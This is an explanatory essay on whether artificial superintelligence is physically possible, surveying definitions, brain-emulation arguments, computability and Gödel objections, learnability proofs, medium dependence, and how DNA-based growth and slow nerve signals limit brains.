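# Whether artificial superintelligence is physically possible, and how computers and living things differ in copying and building themselves

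## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is physically possible?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical artificial system that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an artificial system about as capable as one typical person across most of those tasks. Neither term covers a machine that excels at a single task, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

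In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers began his analysis in *The Singularity* (2010) with that definition. Disputes about whether such a machine could exist are often confused from the start because people mean different things by "superintelligence" and "possible".

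### How good is "super"?

Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. It places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and requires an ASI to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field of human activity. As a rough test, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and finish in a tenth of the time or less.

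The 2010 date keeps the standard fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cutoff, a group of humans could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered counting a system as an ASI once a large group of humans working alongside it would add nothing to its performance. They dropped this definition partly because it might set a much higher bar if people can keep using AI to become more capable.

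A high bar makes the claim of possibility harder to defend, but a successful defense also covers Good's standard of surpassing the cleverest individual. Comparing a machine with a group also changes the task, because a research field consists of ordinary human minds. A machine might therefore outperform the field through speed and numbers alone, without having any thought that a person could not have.

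### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a worked example. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If imitating one neural spike takes a thousand transistor steps in a row, a computer running a billion steps a second could imitate a million spikes a second, or 10,000 times the neuron's rate. At that speed, a year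 of thinking would take about 53 minutes. This rough estimate covers only the passing of signals. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and scientists don't agree on how much computation that takes.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. An academic field is a modest example, since it produces results that no single member could. Collectives do best on work that splits into parallel parts, and they lose time to communication. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner than one.

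A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. A thousand chimpanzees would not draw up a contract in a thousand years, and more time or more chimpanzees would not help. It is much less clear that a similar gap could exist above humans. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so in a limited sense people can already compute whatever a computer can. The advantage of a "better" mind might therefore only be speed.

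Bostrom thought the three forms suit different tasks but could each eventually produce the others. For instance, a very fast mind could use its extra centuries of thinking time to design a better one. If he was right, it is enough to show that one form is possible, and speed looks easiest because it requires no new kind of thought. But getting from speed to quality assumes that a better design exists and can be found.

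### Intelligence as a score

"Far better" implies a scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed some twenty definitions from psychology into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Both later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which uses the scale informally.

Their score is an agent's average success over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting more. In symbols:

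Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every task μ that a computer program could define. V is the agent's expected total reward in that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight.

The tasks had to be weighted unequally, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

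Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is one fairly complex task and the machine fails at nearly all the others. Hutter's mathematical agent AIXI has the highest score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though programs can approximate it. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score respectably by comparison.

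The formula has serious flaws. Program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal computer that runs the program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a language that gives heavy weight to a world in which any departure from some arbitrary behaviour brings zero reward for ever. An AIXI that starts from that language keeps to the behaviour, however foolish, unless the reward it expects from doing so is close to zero. A suitable change of language can move AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the bottom of the scale, or any computable behaviour's score arbitrarily close to the top. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

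Another complaint, in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that performance on tasks with a complexity of 100 bits or less determines almost the entire score, even though almost all tasks are more complex than that. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski criticize the weighting itself, saying they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

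Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally, and they suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could narrow the set to tasks of human interest. In a sufficiently odd language, even human behaviour, if it is computable, would score near the top, so the formula cannot prove that a system could surpass people. It does clearly define what it means for one system to be a more general problem-solver than another.

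### Possible, feasible, soon

ASI is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone knows how to build it or could pay for it. It is feasible if a society could build it with the energy, materials, knowledge and money it has. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of how much energy an ASI would need bears on feasibility. Saying that ASI is likely soon is a forecast. Anything that arrives soon must be feasible, and anything feasible must be physically possible. But not everything physically possible is feasible, and not everything feasible will arrive soon.

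Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which attract most of the attention, don't settle whether superintelligence is physically possible. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was wrong about the date, but that isn't evidence that such machines are physically impossible.

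A shortage of training text could delay ASI without making it physically impossible. Developers train language models on enormous collections of writing, and by an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, high-quality text will run out later this decade. If it does and nothing replaces it, progress might stall for a generation, and every forecast of early ASI would fail. But people learn from far less text. Some training collections run to three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while someone who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would get through about seven billion words, hundreds of times less. People reach human intelligence on a small fraction of even that, with help from their senses and from whatever evolution built in. So at least one kind of physical system learns to think without that much text, and the shortage is a problem for one way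 of building AI.

Claiming that ASI is physically possible is also weaker than claiming that it would be omnipotent. An ASI could not send a signal faster than light or write a program that determines whether any given program will ever halt. When no simulation was good enough to replace an experiment on living things, it would have to wait for the biological processes to run their course. Even with these limits, an ASI could outperform every research institute on Earth.

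### The argument from the brain

The core of the case for possibility is an existence proof. Brains, like that of the human reader in the last example, are physical and they think, so physical things that think are possible. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* sets out Chalmers's formal argument from brains to machines. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it (reproduce its workings on a computer), and that an emulated brain would be AI. It concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long. A defeater is anything that prevents the work, such as a nuclear war.

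That is a forecast with an escape clause, and it stops at the human level. Without the timing, and with the steps that lead higher, the argument for the physical possibility of ASI has five premises:

1. Brains are physical, and they think.
2. A computer can do what matters in that thinking.
3. The brain is not the best thinker that physics allows.
4. Manufactured machines can escape what limits the brain.
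5. There is something worth having above the human level.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that AGI is possible. Premise 3 adds that better thinkers than humans could exist, but leaves open whether they would have to be larger brains. Premise 4 adds that they could be machines, and premise 5 adds that they could be far enough ahead of humans to count as superintelligent.

Dualists, who hold that the mind is something over and above the physical brain, reject premise 1. Few other critics start there.

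Premise 2 has more opponents. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. If he is right, and if human intelligence depends on such physics, ordinary computers will never match people. But the brain would still be a physical object, and an artificial device that used the same physics would still be possible. His objection therefore concerns the substrate (the material that does the thinking) and does not refute the existence proof. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* calls consciousness perhaps the most debated point, both whether an emulated brain could be conscious and whether human intelligence needs consciousness at all. ASI is defined by performance on tasks, so consciousness matters here only if some tasks are impossible without it.

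A critic of premise 3 would say that natural selection has already pushed brains close to the best achievable compromise between speed, size and energy use. The Yudkowsky and Soares supplement takes the opposite view, that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves. The critic has more to prove, because the brain would have to be near the limit in every respect that matters, and one large gap would be enough to support the premise.

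Premise 4 is open to a subtler objection. Neil Lawrence, as Genewein and colleagues report him, argues that people take in and give out information much more slowly than they process it internally, and that this bottleneck forces them to form deep models and abstractions. A machine without the bottleneck might never develop that ability. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to pass on human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

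Someone can reject premise 5 and still accept everything before it. David Deutsch, for example, regards people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Dominitz and Manski raise a related doubt from statistics. In July 2025 about a third of the households in the main American labour survey did not respond. A larger sample with the same response rate would be missing the same share of answers, and even the cleverest analysis of the answers received can't reveal what the other households would have said. An analyst can fill the gap with an assumption, but the stronger the assumption, the less credible the result. Decision theory can rule out options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but it doesn't identify a uniquely best choice among the rest.

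A superintelligence with the same data as a competent statistician would face the same gap on problems of this kind. Dominitz and Manski say only that they see no sign of the dominant machine-learning architecture outperforming humans here, which is a narrower claim than denying premise 5. They also point out that a different type of data can close the gap, such as administrative records on the incomes of people who did not answer. One mind can be better than another at thinking of such a source and working out how to get it.

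## Can a computer do what a brain does?

The second premise of the argument from the brain is that a computer can do what matters in thinking. In the 1930s, before there were electronic computers, several mathematicians tried to define what a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, and their definition is still the basis for debate about this premise.

### What a universal computer can simulate

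In 1936, Alan Turing defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can carry out the computation of any other Turing machine whose description is on the tape. Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition in a different way that same year. According to the Church-Turing thesis, these definitions cover all computation, so a universal Turing machine can calculate any function that a person could calculate by a fixed method. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "fixed method" is an informal idea.

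The thesis is about methods, so it leaves open whether a brain, or any other physical object, might do something that no method can. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer, running the right program, from the system. A machine operates by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it moves, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion could be written down in full.

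Turing's own machine doesn't meet this standard under Newtonian physics. A pendulum's position can vary continuously, and a finite string of symbols can only approximate a position with infinitely many decimal places. Deutsch showed that a universal quantum computer doesn't have this problem with any system that has a finite number of distinguishable states. The physics of black holes suggests that every bounded region of space is such a system. The maximum number of states for a region with the surface area of a skull has more than 10^67 digits, but it is finite. Deutsch left open whether nature obeys his principle.

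Quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing's machine. They can do some jobs faster and produce true randomness. So known quantum effects would not let a brain calculate anything that an ordinary computer could not, though the ordinary computer might take vastly longer.

Deutsch insisted that his principle is a claim about the world and could be false. Logic does not forbid a device that determines whether any given program will halt, although no Turing machine can do this. Pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects whose behaviour matches addition and multiplication.

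If Deutsch's principle is true and a brain is a finite physical system, a program that behaves just as that brain does is possible in theory. The principle does not identify the program, provide a way to find it, or limit the time and memory it might need. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a head could satisfy the principle and still need far more computing resources than any civilization could supply.

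### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, who communicated Deutsch's paper to the Royal Society, doubts that all physics is computable. His proposal that understanding depends on undiscovered physics rests largely on an argument from logic, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and Penrose developed in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs as follows:

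1. Suppose some program produces exactly the truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish. Logicians can turn the program into a formal system, F, with axioms and rules for deriving theorems.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such system that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, F does not prove G.
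4. G is therefore true, since F does indeed not prove it.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
6. So the mathematician can establish a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. The same goes for any program, so no program matches the mathematician.

The standard reply concerns the fifth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can usually prove that conditional statement too. To outdo F, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to describe all of the mathematician's abilities. Nobody knows that humans reason consistently. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. A program that matched a mathematician's brain would also be far too long for the mathematician to check. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf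 pointed out in 1967 that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so the argument should apply to what they would accept after careful reflection. But this replaces real mathematicians with ideal ones, whose beliefs someone still has to prove consistent. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical questions that no human could ever settle.

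Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, much more argument would be needed to show that ASI is impossible. G is an obscure statement about numbers, and a second program with one extra axiom can prove it. A system that could never prove its own G might still be better than every mathematician at proving the theorems mathematicians care about. Penrose would say that all understanding involves the insight behind step 5, but Gödel's theorem does not show that.

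### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith raise a different objection, comparing building human-level AI to building a perpetual motion machine. As Rapaport explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they say mathematics cannot predict complex systems in this way, so nobody can build human-level AI.

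A "complex" system here means one that loses information when averaged over time and space, and whose next step depends on more than the last step or two, so the usual statistical models don't fit it. Landgrebe and Smith give turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest examples. They argue that an approximate model would not help, because its errors grow exponentially.

They have a point about prediction, but human-level AI has to match a brain's capabilities, which doesn't require predicting what any particular brain will do. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon two months from now, because tiny measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Yet climate models built on the same physics can run for a simulated century and produce the right kinds of storms and seasons. Likewise, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of someone's brain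 would soon think different thoughts from the original, if only because its molecules jostle randomly, but it would be just as intelligent.

Rapaport distinguishes simulating a function from emulating it. A machine simulates a function if it produces the right outputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. He notes that there is no generic brain, so a machine would have to emulate a particular person's. Human intelligence varies, and a human-level machine only has to fall within that range. People don't have perfect models of the world either. Human drivers cope with traffic they cannot predict exactly, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents, even without a mathematical proof of its safety.

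He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse "we don't know how" with "it can't be done". Mathematicians have proved that no program solves the halting problem by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility without such a proof. They instead cite the failures of existing mathematics and note that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought the necessary revolution in mathematics would not come. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have been just as pessimistic. Engineers also don't always need a full model first. People built steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can model completely.

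Language is a difficult case for their argument. They consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably does respond that way, though he treated whether it understands anything as a separate question.

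### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect training data would not be enough to make a computer do what a brain does. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they offer a formal proof, and they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" and argue that something possible in principle may not be achievable in practice.

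They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. The data contain no errors, and every learning method, present or future, is available at no cost. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

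Here s is a situation, n is the number of bits it takes to describe one, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |B_s|/|B|. The program A has to beat that probability by ε(n), which can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer's probability of success can also be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

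Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that this task, though it sounds easy, is intractable. As n grows, any method's running time grows faster than every fixed power of n, so realistic situations would require astronomical resources. More exactly, the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method and most computer scientists believe none exists.

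The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be hard. Given a source of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, the problem is to tell which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task could run it on the examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this several times, and see whether any program beat chance. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it seems.

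Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, finds that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is flawed because it changes the meaning of D. They define the engineer's task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on Hirahara's strings, so it would not solve his problem and there would be no contradiction. The proof works if the engineer's method is required to work on every distribution, but then the theorem means only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

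This objection looks decisive against the theorem as a claim about people. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Hirahara's problem as somewhat unnatural, with "no special connection to human cognition". Human behaviour is full of structure, and so are the situations people face. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain patterns at many scales. A learning method succeeds when its inductive bias, its built-in preference for certain kinds of pattern, suits the material. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof, with the words changed, would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, yet a neural network learned to do that in 2012. Children learn human behaviour within years, partly from examples, so the task is not hopeless for every learner.

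Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that has no learnable pattern. For instance, people can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms are very hard to infer from their results. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is so small. On paper, they write down the intermediate steps, and learning may be easier if the data include those steps. Hiding the steps can make learning impossible. For example, no learner could predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, but that wouldn't suggest that human intelligence is unlearnable.

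Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machine learning will reach AGI. Researchers might never find the right inductive biases. But even a repaired theorem would matter less to the second premise than it seems, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that a human-like program exists and deny only that anyone could find it by learning in a reasonable time.

### Whether thinking needs living cells

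In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta also focuses more on practice than on principle, asking whether people could feasibly run a brain's processes in a different material. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different substrate, and if that description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do. Digital computers meet both conditions. Another kind of switch could in theory replace a laptop's transistors, and the software would run as before, though perhaps less efficiently.

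She thinks brains fail one condition or the other, depending on how detailed the description is. Artificial neural networks run on ordinary chips, but they only roughly imitate the brain's electrical signals and leave out its chemistry. Neurons pass most of their messages to each other by releasing chemicals, and each neuron has many chemical sensors. Other brain cells, the glia, also take part in the signalling. A description that included all of these molecules might be rich enough, but simulating it for even one circuit involved in a mental task would take too much computation.

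Chirimuuta gives an evolutionary argument for why all that detail matters. Suppose someone signals with an arm. A digital code that recognizes only "up" and "down" conveys one bit. A code that uses the arm's angle conveys much more, but it is easier to misread and harder to transfer to an object that does not bend like an arm. If a brain were independent of its material, the fine details of its cells would be irrelevant to thinking, and their signalling capacity would be wasted. An animal that has to find its own food can't waste much, so brains probably evolved to use those details.

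This is a good argument that brains are efficient, but a weaker one that a machine needs the same materials to perform as well, because an engineer with a power station can waste energy that an animal can't. A cell can also use only so much detail because, as Chirimuuta acknowledges, molecules jostle at random and signals interfere with one another. She treats how much a model can leave out as an open question in neuroscience, and cites a 2018 simulation by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which a drastically simplified model of a patch of cortex did surprisingly well against a detailed one. She has not calculated the resources needed to simulate the chemistry, but says such estimates could show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something on a cosmic scale.

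Attempts to emulate real brains give her some support. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Decades of attempts to reproduce the worm's behaviour from that wiring have had only limited success, partly because chemical signals also travel between neurons with no direct connection.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of almost all of a fruit fly's brain, which has nearly 140,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The only chemistry in the model is an estimate of which transmitter each neuron releases, which determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Experiments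 on living flies confirmed further predictions. For these circuits, at least, the model did not need most of the molecular detail. But the circuits studied control feeding and grooming, which are fairly stereotyped behaviours, and the model does not learn. Chirimuuta gives learning as an example of what such models miss, because the changes it makes in a brain depend on chemical processes that they leave out.

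A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's, and just mapping their connections would be a huge job. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of roughly one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains around half a billion synapses. Emulating a human brain is therefore a long way off, even if simple model neurons turn out to be good enough.

ASI doesn't depend on emulating the brain, however. The network that learned to classify ImageNet borrowed little from the brain beyond layers of simple connected units, and language models hold conversations without any counterpart to the brain's chemistry. Machines can therefore do much of the work in these tasks without whatever living cells contribute in humans. Chirimuuta considers human-like AGI infeasible on digital hardware, but she defines it as having the full set of human capacities, including consciousness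 and understanding, and achieving them by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that neural networks may have, now or in the future, an "alien form of information processing" that people might want to call intelligence. A superintelligence that worked this way would still qualify as one, because the definition concerns performance.

Chirimuuta's argument would count against the possibility of digital ASI if some important tasks need the brain's own methods. Learning from small amounts of experience is plausibly one such task, since current networks need far more data than people do. Even then, she thinks human-like AGI might be built through synthetic biology, with living neurons as the hardware, although she considers this unrealistic at present. Such a machine would be artificial, but its makers would have to grow it from cells, and it would face many of the limits that growth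 imposes on brains.

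## How does growing from DNA limit what a brain can be?

Every brain begins as one cell, which divides repeatedly. Each new cell has to receive everything a cell needs, including the equipment for dividing. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself, including its copying equipment, in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

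### How a machine can build a copy of itself

Self-replication looks impossible for two reasons. A machine is normally more complicated than what it makes, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a plan also seems to need a plan that contains a plan of itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has four components:

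- a constructor, which reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the loose parts;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

The constructor reads the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine. Because the copier duplicates the description, the description doesn't have to describe itself, which would require an endless series of plans.

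A universal constructor is a machine that can build anything in its range, including itself, from a stored description. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes the version that von Neumann designed in detail, which operates on a grid of squares. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, one machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time to simulate. Pesavento published the first working version, somewhat simplified, in 1995.

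Cells follow the same scheme. DNA is the description, and the enzymes that duplicate it are the copier. The constructor is the machinery that reads genes and makes proteins, and the controller is the network of chemical signals that switches genes on and off and times cell division. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene, but he suspected that real genes give only "general cues" about what to build.

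He also showed that the description can include an extra machine, F, which the constructor builds alongside the copy. A random change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually produces a machine that cannot reproduce, while a change to the description of F produces one that still reproduces but makes a different by-product. An animal's brain is like F because its wiring can change from one generation to the next without damaging the machinery that copies DNA and makes proteins. That machinery has stayed much the same in all living things. Brains can therefore evolve, but only into forms that this machinery can build.

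### Living things had no outside help

In *Computers vs. Cells (and Minds)*, the neuroscientist Martin Sereno starts by asking where the first machine came from, a question von Neumann did not ask. Living things had to arise without a designer, and they have had to build, repair and reproduce themselves ever since. People do all of this for computers. They replace a disk drive when it fails, and they edit and restart a program when it crashes. No one can restart a line of cells, so every cell alive today comes from an unbroken series of cells going back to the origin of life, each of which divided before it died.

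Sereno thinks that having an intelligent maintainer must "open up new routes to intelligence", because a computer can use designs that could never have built or maintained themselves. Living things face at least three restrictions that computers avoid.

Cells have to make all the parts of a brain. A cell reads each gene three letters at a time, and nearly every triplet stands for one of twenty amino acids. The amino acids join into a chain, which folds into a protein. The cell can change the order of the amino acids but not how they attract and repel one another. Because these forces fold the chain, a gene of a few hundred bytes is enough to produce a protein with thousands of atoms in precise positions, and the entire DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* takes up less storage space than Microsoft Word. But building with proteins restricts animals to structures that proteins can form or assemble,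 in water, at temperatures that proteins can survive. Animals get iron and copper from their food and build both into proteins, yet no known animal has grown a metal wire to carry its nerve signals.

Each neuron also has to stay alive, so it contains a full set of DNA, the machinery for making proteins, and mitochondria, which supply its energy. Calculations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* suggest that parts of a neuron less than about five thousandths of a millimetre across don't have room for the mitochondria needed to power their signals. A transistor can be far smaller because its power comes from outside.

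The second restriction is that every step in evolution has to produce animals that can survive and breed. An engineer can spend years on prototypes that don't work, but an animal whose brain doesn't work leaves no descendants. This can preserve an awkward design for millions of years. The nerve that controls most of the muscles of the voice box leaves the brain, runs down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and comes back up the neck. In the fish-like ancestors of mammals, the corresponding route was fairly direct. As necks gradually grew longer, so did the nerve, and in a giraffe the detour is several metres. An engineer would move the nerve to the other side of the artery, but there seems to be no series of small, workable changes by which evolution could do the same.

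Finally, what an animal learns does not get into the DNA it passes on. Learning changes the connections between neurons, and no known process translates those changes into the genes of an egg or sperm, so a mathematician's children still have to learn to count. Sereno points out that cells copy and repair DNA, but never read one sequence and write a different one in response, as a computer does with code. An animal's experience affects the genes of later generations almost entirely through how many offspring the animal has.

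### The genome is too short to list the brain's connections

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain's 86 billion or so neurons have about 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the target of every synapse would need

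10^14 × log₂(86 × 10^9) ≈ 3.6 × 10^15 bits

The list is nearly 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. Zador (2019) makes the same calculation with rounder numbers in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the number of neurons could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, but that range changes the number of bits needed for each synapse by less than one. Neurons also connect mostly to others nearby, which makes the list shorter. If each neuron could connect only to its 100,000 nearest neighbours, each synapse would take about 17 bits, and the list would still be about 270,000 times too long. Recording the strength of each connection would make it longer again.

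The wiring of a very small brain would fit in a genome. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* have about 7,000 synapses, so listing each synapse's target neuron takes roughly 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms from the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Zador concludes that the DNA of larger animals must encode rules for growing a brain. Short rules can produce a lot of wiring. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size, although the grid wouldn't do anything very interesting. Real brains seem to repeat modules. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and sound have quite similar wiring, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the whole cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

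Such rules can still produce detailed behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate in this way, and that even what animals learn depends on circuits that prepare them to learn quickly.

The genome's size limits which brains can grow. A genome of 6.2 billion bits can specify at most 2^(6.2 billion) starting designs, a tiny fraction of the possible wiring diagrams. Chance and experience then alter the details, but only by adjusting a brain that has already grown. Engineers don't have this restriction, because they can set each of a neural network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to any value the hardware can represent.

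That freedom is only useful to someone who can find good values, because nearly all of the wiring diagrams that DNA can't specify would be useless. The calculation shows that evolution never had the chance to test most of them, but not that a brain wired in any of these ways would think better than a human brain.

### Slow signals

A nerve signal travels along an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output. The axon's membrane contains ion channels, tiny pores that open when the voltage changes. Charged sodium atoms flow in through the open channels, and the resulting current raises the voltage in the next stretch of membrane, which opens the channels there. The axon has to regenerate the signal in this way as it travels. Many longer axons have a fatty coating called myelin, which makes the signal much faster by letting it jump between gaps in the coating.

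*Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis* estimates that signals travel between regions of healthy human brains at about 3 to 60 metres per second. At those speeds, a signal takes 2.5 to 50 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. An electrical signal in an ordinary cable travels millions of times faster, at around 200,000 kilometres per second, and covers the same distance in less than a billionth of a second. Signals in the thin wires inside a chip are slower than in a cable, but still much faster than in axons.

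The slow end of the range is more typical. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured speeds in four fibre bundles in 17 patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and found mostly slow connections and a few very fast ones. Thin axons without myelin are slower still, at around 0.2 metres per second, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of mice.

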